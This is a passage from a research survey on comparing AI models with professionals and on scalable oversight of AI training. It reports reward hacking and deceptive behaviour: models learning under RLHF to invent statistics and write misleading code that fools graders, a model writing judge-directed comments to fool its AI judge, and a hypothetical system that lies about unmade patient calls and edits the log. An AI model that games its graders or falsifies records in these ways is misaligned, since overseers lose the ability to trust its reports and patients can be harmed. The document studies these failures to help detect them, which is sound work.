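When a program can check the result, a model can keep improving without anyone judging each answer. In chess, a program can use the rules to determine who won. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself instead of imitating human games, so it was not limited to a human level of play. Zhang and colleagues mention that it far surpassed earlier champion chess programs. Their own models, which imitated amateurs, reached an amateur rating.

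Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) described how a version of that model proved a longstanding result about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear. The proof checker Lean then verified the proof. Models can therefore find solutions human experts had not found, which the chess experiments could not show.

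Most medical work has no such check. Expert judgement is likely to matter longest there, and it is also where models are hardest to compare with professionals.

### How models compare with professionals on GDPval

GDPval is the broadest of these comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet, and came with any files needed.

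For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They could prefer either one or call it a tie. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time.

When OpenAI released the results in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o, from the spring of 2024, scored 13.7%, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries*. On the *GDPval* conference poster (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), the top model reached about 74%. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April then gave higher scores for several models.

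| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| Top model on the 2026 poster | About 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Counting ties as successes makes the models look better. If a model won 40% of comparisons, lost 40% and tied the rest, it would be as good as the professionals but would score 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore shows wins alone by default. Even so, a score of 84.9% means the professionals' work won only about 15% of the time.

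OpenAI has since reported GDPval results that compare models with one another instead of with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, used a version of the test with Elo ratings, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, which had itself outscored the professionals. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

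### Whether formatting helps the models win

Models may win partly because their work looks good. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) noted that the original results varied widely by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, but 45% on spreadsheets, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. The Decoder suggested that neat layout and strong visuals had influenced the graders, and OpenAI partly credited Claude's score to its pleasing graphics.

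The comparison between file types can't isolate the effect of file type, because plain-text tasks also differed in occupation and kind of work. An experiment with GPT-5 is more informative. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to check its work and inspect the layout of its files, and had a judge model choose the best of four versions. These changes removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Better presentation probably accounted for much of that improvement, although the model also checked its work for mistakes.

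Grading should account for presentation, because a banker whose slides are unreadable has done the job badly. But if a grader prefers a tidy spreadsheet with a wrong formula to a plain one that is correct, the score measures the wrong thing. Regrading the same GDPval work with the formatting removed would show how often this happens, but nobody has done so yet.

### Physicians and a clinical chatbot

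HealthBench Professional compares models with physicians on consultations, clinical documents and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians scored 43.7 even with unlimited time and web access, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. In July, OpenAI reported scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 for a competitor's model.

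OpenAI built both the test and the system that scored highest on it at release. It may have based the scoring criteria on qualities it was already training into its models. The original HealthBench bases most of the score on what an answer contains, so if the new test does the same, a physician who writes a short, correct reply would score lower than a model that covers everything. The scores cannot show which reply would have been better for the patient.

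The choice of cases probably worked against the models. About a third came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. OpenAI has made the test public, so others can check it.

In a separate trial before release, physicians rated 99.6% of the chatbot's responses safe and accurate across 6,924 conversations from their everyday work. If the share was similar for whole conversations, about 28 conversations were not rated safe and accurate. Whether that is acceptable depends on what went wrong and how often physicians make comparable mistakes.

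### What these comparisons leave out

GDPval gives the model a precise request and all the files it needs, then grades a single attempt. In real work, finding out what the client wants is often the hard part, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The test also leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues, confidential information and tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. A physician who saw the man with the tight chest could examine him and do an ECG before deciding anything.

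An average also counts every loss equally, whether a report lost because of an awkward heading or because it would bankrupt the client. A professional who is slightly worse on most tasks but never makes such a serious mistake may still be the better choice.

Models do far worse on some other professional tests. For a test called GDP.pdf, Surge AI, which sells training data, had physicians, lawyers, bankers and other professionals write and grade 100 tasks based on the documents they work with. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12% on difficult tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. These scores show that models still fail at a lot of specialist work, but without scores for professionals on the same tasks, we can't tell whether people would do better.

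Performance on GDPval is only loosely related to how much people use the models at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared 19 types of business department and found that use of the company's most advanced models tended to grow faster where GDPval scores had improved more. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 departments, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance.

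All these comparisons also depend on professionals recognising the better work. GDPval's graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders would agree about that often if each picked the better version 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently. With such graders, a model that was better than the professionals at every task would win only 82% of comparisons. Recent models already score about that high, so graders like these might not detect much further improvement, or notice if a model had only become better at persuading them.

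## Noticing when trainers can no longer judge the system

A physician may approve a reply that recommends antacids to a man with a tight chest because the reply cites a study she has no time to look up. If the study does not exist, her approval rewards the model for inventing it. If physicians approve enough replies like this, further training can make the model better at winning approval without making it better at medicine, and approval rates alone would not show the difference.

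### The reward for being correct

Suppose graders accept correct answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. If a share $p$ of the model's answers is correct, the average approval is

$$pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f)$$

If trainers approve a fraction $t$ of correct answers and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the average reward is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one by $t - f$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, replacing ten wrong answers in every hundred with correct ones adds eight approvals on average. If $f$ rises to 0.8, it adds only one. If $f$ exceeds $t$, wrong answers are rewarded more than correct ones.

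Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this margin does during training with GRPO, the algorithm also used in rubric training. In their model, the share of wrong answers, $q$, changes over training time $\tau$ at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{d\tau} = -\eta \, \frac{t-f}{\sigma} \, q^2(1-q)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of $t - f$ determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. When $t - f$ is zero, the model drifts. Rad and colleagues added artificial grading errors to Python programming tasks and found the same reversal in a small language model.

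The formula treats grading errors as random, and models tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of mistake 5% of the time. The best score was still 0.851 when the checker made each kind 40% of the time, error rates that leave a margin of only 0.2.

Grading errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging than other errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment it describes, a checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with that checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

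An average margin can hide such a weakness. For example, physicians might accept 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 95% of wrong ones that cite an invented study. If only 5% of the wrong answers cite one, $f$ is 0.33 and the margin is a healthy 0.57. But physicians accept these answers more often than correct ones, so training will favour them. Even if the physicians remain just as careful, by the time 90% of the wrong answers cite an invented study, $f$ is 0.89 and the margin has almost gone.

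A developer can try to correct the reward for the grader's measured error rates, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) proposes. In this example, the rates measured at the start would soon be out of date.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The graders were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Graders earned more for correct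 verdicts.

The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and reward | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
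| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, graders' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The graders spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the higher approval.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If half of the model's answers were correct, the margin $t - f$ equals one minus twice the error rate, so it would have fallen from 0.14 to −0.17. On that assumption, further training on these graders' verdicts would have rewarded wrong answers.

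The models had learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently for a wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so graders relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. During training, the reward had depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

### Objections and newer results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for question answering were never given the passage. The training software also cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

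Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but it did not lose accuracy as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where cut-off problem descriptions affected about a third of the data.

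Wen's team defended the design as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post about the same critique. They argued that people with little time cannot check long documents and that many companies cannot afford to train on full texts.

The critique casts doubt on the size of the original effect, at least for question answering. It also identifies a condition to avoid, which is grading without the source material. A physician who grades advice without the patient's record is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage.

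In a newer experiment from Google DeepMind, the judge saw the full question and the pattern still appeared. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers weakened the judge further, it failed sooner.

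Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the trained model's answers included comments written as though it were the judge. No human graded these answers, and a person would probably have noticed some of the tricks. Kenton and colleagues point out that a team cannot tell when the decline begins without known answers, which teams in medicine or law usually lack. Judge models cause similar trouble when they wrongly mark rubric criteria as met, so replacing the physician with a model does not remove the problem.

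### Modelling what the grader believes

Sometimes a grader approves bad work because she is mistaken about what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers interpret a rating as a judgement of what the grader thinks happened. They describe behaviour as a set of features, such as "finished the task", and write

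$$\text{true value} = \sum_i x_i R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \hat{x}_i R_i$$

The number $x_i$ measures how much feature $i$ is actually present, $\hat{x}_i$ is the grader's estimate of $x_i$, and $R_i$ is how much she values the feature.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that gives a user the answer they want and secretly changes a file to make it look true. Suppose a clinic manager asks whether the system has made all the follow-up calls to patients. It has made none, but it replies yes and edits the call log to match. The manager values completed calls at +10 and a falsified log at −20. She sees only the reply and the log, so she rates the work +10, although its true value to her is −20.

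Ordinary training would assign the +10 to falsifying the log, since that is what the system actually did. A developer who knew what the manager believed could assign it to completed calls instead. But the manager's rating gives no information about how bad falsification is, because she never thought it had occurred. To learn that, the developer would have to show her cases where the falsification was visible. Lang and Forré prove that the values can be recovered in full if the grader's beliefs across the rated cases span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur.

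Nobody can write down everything a manager believes, so Lang and Forré suggest approximating her beliefs with the internal representations of a large AI model, though they have not tested this. For now, it is easier to show graders more of what happened. In *OSReward* (2026), judges of computer tasks saw only the last five screenshots, and their rate of wrongly accepting failures rose from 20% to 37% when a task ran past 16 steps. A developer can also ask graders to write down what they think the system did, then compare their accounts with its log.

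### Experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts notice bad AI output. Their system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first rated 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each on a five-point scale.

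The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

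If these figures were acceptance rates in training, $t$ would be 0.90, $f$ would be 0.56 and the margin would be 0.34. This is only an illustration, because the experts were checking scores rather than training a model, and the calculation counts a neutral 3 as acceptance.

If graders approved 90% of correct answers and 56% of wrong ones, a model that went from 50% to 60% correct would raise its approval from 73% to 76.4%. A model that stayed at 50% would reach about the same approval if graders accepted 63% of its wrong answers instead. A team that tracked only approval could not tell which had happened.

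Real errors may be harder to catch than these planted ones. Dong and colleagues left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video, and they had not trained a model to make the errors persuasive. One biology video contained an unplanted mistake, placing the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis when it happens earlier. All 12 experts rated the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge had flagged the mistake.

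### Four tests to run during training

**Planted errors.** The developer mixes known wrong answers with known correct ones and sends them to the experts as ordinary work. The wrong ones give $f$ and the correct ones give $t$. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 44%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

so the true rate probably lies between 34% and 54%. The uncertainty is larger when comparing two such rounds, and a fall of less than about 14 points could be chance. Asking more experts about the same few errors helps less than adding new errors, since some errors are simply harder to see.

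Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a reply about chest pain with the warning about the heart removed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI reviewers searched ten psychology papers for 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged sound passages. The developer should also plant wrong answers that the current model wrote and earlier graders approved, because training can make a model's errors more convincing than those a researcher makes up.

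**Slower second reviews.** A second expert checks a random sample of approved answers with no time limit and with access to the full record, but without seeing the first verdict. This expert may overturn a large share of them even when the model is mostly right. If 80% of answers are correct and graders perform as in the EduPanel illustration, about 13% of the approved answers are wrong. The second reviewer needs the right specialty as well as more time, since extra time would not have helped someone who did not know when DNA is copied.

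**Outcomes known later.** In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot and rate it before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Ratings of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, and 64% of the buyers it advised regretted their purchase. Ratings of a chatbot trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. For a physician, the outcome might be the eventual diagnosis, and for a lawyer, whether the court accepted the filing. Such evidence arrives slowly, and a team needs many cases because a good answer can still precede a bad outcome.

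**Approval against a held-out check.** As with rubrics, the developer plots approval alongside a held-out check, such as accuracy on cases with confirmed diagnoses. The reward model's accuracy at predicting the experts' choices is a poor substitute, because it can barely change when some of the training labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 10% of the preference labels used to train a reward model, and the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

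The team should decide before training how large a change will make it stop. Otherwise, it can always cite rising approval as a reason to continue.

| Result | Likely explanation | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts catch fewer planted errors, with no change in false alarms | Wrong answers have become more convincing, or experts less careful | Stop training on these marks and return to the last version before the fall |
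| Catches and false alarms both rise | Experts have become stricter | Recalculate $t - f$ and check the instructions before changing the model |
| Slower reviewers overturn many approvals | Experts have the knowledge but not the time | Collect fewer, slower judgements and discard the hurried ones |
| Slower reviewers also miss known errors | The reviewers lack the knowledge | Find the right specialist, and until then stop using approval as the reward for these tasks |
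| Approved answers often turn out badly | Experts are rating the impression an answer makes | Wait for outcomes before rating similar cases |
| Approval rises while the held-out check stalls or falls | Reward hacking | Stop, go back to the best version on the held-out check and read the highest-rated answers since |
| The held-out check rises while approval stays flat | Experts can no longer see the improvement | Keep the model, but stop relying on these experts to guide further training |

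The answers themselves can also be a warning sign. Chandna and colleagues began their investigation after noticing that a trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the judge accepted more wrong answers. Human experts who write shorter comments or approve answers faster may be getting used to the task, but either change is a good reason to run the next round of planted errors early.

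### Why the discovery may come late

The physician reads one answer at a time and doesn't see how approval changes over training. Even if she did, she might not know that rising approval can be a bad sign. The developer sees the trend but may be unable to tell that the cited study is false. Wen and colleagues add that developers often find faults by reading a few examples, which fails when the examples are persuasive enough to fool the developers too.

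Deference can further delay the discovery that trainers can no longer judge the system. Now that models outperform professionals on some tests, a physician who disagrees with one may assume that she has missed something. Experts in the EduPanel study let more than half of the planted errors pass, although they did not simply copy the AI and revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error. In training, those verdicts would have been used as the reward.

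A model's explanations can make its answers harder to judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of an AI's answers correct when they also saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, although only half of the answers were right.

Asking trainers to justify their choices is not a reliable safeguard. Wu had 50 online workers choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. The workers missed 91% of the swaps, and many wrote reasons for choices they had not made. They were not experts judging their own field, and such experts might notice more often.

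None of these studies measured how long a real team takes to discover the problem, or whether teaching trainers about AI would shorten the delay. A simple precaution is to add an "I could not check this" button beside the ratings. The developer should leave answers marked this way out of the reward and count them for each type of task. If physicians press the button more often as training goes on, that warns the team of a problem that approval figures would not have shown.

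## Helping trainers judge work beyond their own ability

If physicians keep pressing the "I could not check this" button, the developer can stop training on their marks or find a way to make the answers easier to check, which researchers call scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments. In most of these, the judges were online workers or AI models rather than subject experts.

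### Testing help on people who lack the expertise

To test whether a form of help works, researchers need people who can't do the task alone and someone who knows the right answer. A test design called sandwiching provides both by placing the model between two groups. Non-experts train or question the model using the help being tested, and experts who took no part then check the result. For example, office workers could use an AI critic to choose between replies to the man with the tight chest, and cardiologists could mark their choices. The help is more effective the closer the office workers come to the cardiologists' standard.

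Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in 2022. In that test, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

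In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online workers questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The workers got 55% right alone and 71% after questioning a chatbot. The chatbot was right on 75%, so the workers would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Reading arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot did not significantly improve the workers' overall accuracy, but it helped when the chatbot was wrong.

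In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also got 73%. The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, perhaps because they took support for any detail as support for the conclusion.

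Sandwiching loses its reference point when the model becomes better than the experts. Suppose the experts are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and help makes an office worker right about 95%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree on

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

or 86% of questions. Someone who shared all the experts' mistakes would agree with them on every question, and so would score higher despite being a worse judge. Researchers can avoid this by using questions with answers from another source, such as a proof or a later diagnosis. Otherwise, they have to test the help on easier tasks and hope that it also works on harder ones.

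### Splitting an answer into parts

A physician who can't judge a two-page reply may still be able to judge each statement in it. The developer has a model break the reply into claims and search for evidence about each one. The physician checks the claims one at a time, and a fixed rule combines her verdicts, for instance by rejecting any reply that contains a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains a more ambitious version from 2018, iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

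Models are good at splitting a reply into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 409 of 410 extracted claims matched the original text, and only three claims were missing. Models can also do much of the checking. For *FineVerify* (2026), people reviewed two models' verdicts on whether the evidence supported each part of an answer, and agreed with about 96% of them. But if each verdict has a 96% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts on a long reply are right is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

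Splitting a reply into claims also can't reveal an omission. Every claim in the friendly antacid reply might be true, and the reply would still be dangerous because it doesn't mention the heart. The physician therefore has to ask separately what the reply leaves out.

When a task is split into parts, some of the parts may still be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to a conclusion, and argues that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting can make verdicts worse if the evidence doesn't match the individual claims.

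The most detailed study of people using such a system is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Its AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of online raters working without it.

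The AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's search results and quoted evidence. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

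Showing raters more of the AI's work helped them more when the AI was right, but could hurt them when it was wrong. On the 280 sentences, seeing the evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that AI explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. Retrieved passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks, but people may do better with the whole document for complex ones.

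The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. Showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, reduced it. A developer who gives physicians such a tool should therefore keep comparing their accuracy with that of physicians who work without it.

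### AI-written critiques

A critique lists the faults in an answer, so the trainer only has to confirm them. For example, a physician reads a reply and then a list of objections, such as "does not mention the heart" or "the cited study does not exist", and checks each one before marking the reply.

Several critics together find more errors than one does. In Litvak's planted-error test, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Combining critics would also combine their false alarms, and a trainer would have to separate the real errors from these.

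Trainers may be unable to tell an AI critic's valid objections from its invalid ones. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist accepted three of an AI reviewer's criticisms of a paper while noting each time, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure". If the developer trained the critic on such verdicts, it could learn to write objections that merely sound reasonable.

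A second model can criticise the critique, so the person only has to judge the points in dispute. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. On school mathematics questions, they were right 66% of the time alone, 83% when they compared two people's answers, and 91% when they also compared two critiques of those answers.

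Much of that gain came from involving more people. With the same total effort as the last method, a majority vote of people who answered alone was right 82% of the time. A vote among people who had compared two answers was right 87% of the time.

The graduates then judged AI answers to harder mathematics questions. They got 44% right alone, 69% after comparing the answers of a large Qwen model, and 70% (one more answer out of 64) after also comparing its critiques. The method helped them judge answers they could not have produced, but accuracy fell to 66% when the researchers added another layer of critiques.

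People also tend to correct too little of an AI's work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators correcting AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), subject experts asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests mostly began by grading the tests themselves. This protects them from the AI's influence, but it is only possible when they can do the task without help.

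### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. One copy might argue that the man needs an antacid, and the other might reply that heartburn doesn't usually start when someone climbs stairs. Each copy sees the other's earlier arguments and can point out what they omit. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

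Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read an exchange and chose again. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of up to 100 words.

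Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not change it significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic, so debate corrected some errors. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started ten points lower, which left more room for improvement.

Confidence-weighted votes by several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first didn't improve accuracy further. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

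In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. However, a single round of debate did not help Jain and colleagues' raters, who could already search the web.

Debate can also be a training method. In their experiment where a Gemini model learned to fool its judge, Kenton and colleagues also trained a version with an opponent. The model wrote a solution and then, in a second role, criticised it. The judge read both. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critique earned $1-r$, so each role gained by exposing the other's mistakes.

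Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while with the critic it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. For a team that can't tell when to stop training, the lasting accuracy is more valuable than the extra two points. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A model did all the judging in this experiment, so it isn't yet known whether a human judge would resist such tactics.

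### Formal and experimental checks

Sometimes trainers can use a test instead of judging the answer themselves. When a proof checker such as Lean verifies a model's proof, the mathematician only has to check that the model translated the original claim correctly into Lean.

That translation can introduce errors that are easy to miss. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists several causes, including missing brackets, missing assumptions and Lean's own conventions. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. Lean still accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, so *FaithSieve* (2026) treats a successful check as strong evidence only if the statement faithfully matches the original step.

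*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three wrongly stated theorems that survived several rounds of an AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. These reports come from individual projects and don't show how often a typical mathematician would catch such an error.

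Experiments can do a similar job in other fields. If a model predicts that a compound will dissolve in water, a chemist can test the prediction without understanding how the model reached it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes false claims. If three checks each pass at most 20% of false claims and make their mistakes independently, at most 0.8% of false claims (0.2³) will pass all three.

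A check can also cover less than what matters. The man with the tight chest could have narrowed arteries despite a normal resting ECG. A physician has to decide what a test result would prove before the developer uses it as a reward.

### Letting specialists rule out one option

A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements alone.

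Suppose each question has $K$ options, one of them correct. A specialist rules out one wrong option, and every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. When the model answers wrongly, the chance that it has picked the ruled-out option is $1/(K-1)$. If its accuracy is $A$, it therefore picks the ruled-out option at the rate

$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1 - (K-1)q$$

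With four options and a rate of 5%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Yin and colleagues count how often the model avoids the ruled-out option instead. If that rate is $\hat{q}$, their estimate is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

Substituting $\hat{q} = 1 - q$ gives the same formula as before.

The calculation depends on the even draw. If specialists ruled out only absurd options that the model never chose, $q$ would be zero and the model would appear perfect. Yin and colleagues prevent this by assigning one specialist to each option and choosing a specialist at random for each question. The specialist says whether the answer belongs to their field, which either identifies the correct answer or rules out one option.

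The specialists also have to be right, and their fields must not overlap. If 2% of the options they rule out are correct, a model with a true accuracy of 85% on four-option questions would pick the ruled-out option 6.6% of the time, and the formula would give its accuracy as about 80%.

Ruling out an option also provides less information than giving the answer. To match the precision of one known answer, the developer needs

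$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

ruled-out options. This comes to about 3.4 for a model that is 85% accurate with four options, but 71 for one that is 20% accurate with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the method by having a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and medical abstracts by type of disease. The table gives the estimated accuracy and its average standard deviation within a run. The combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise of the other two.

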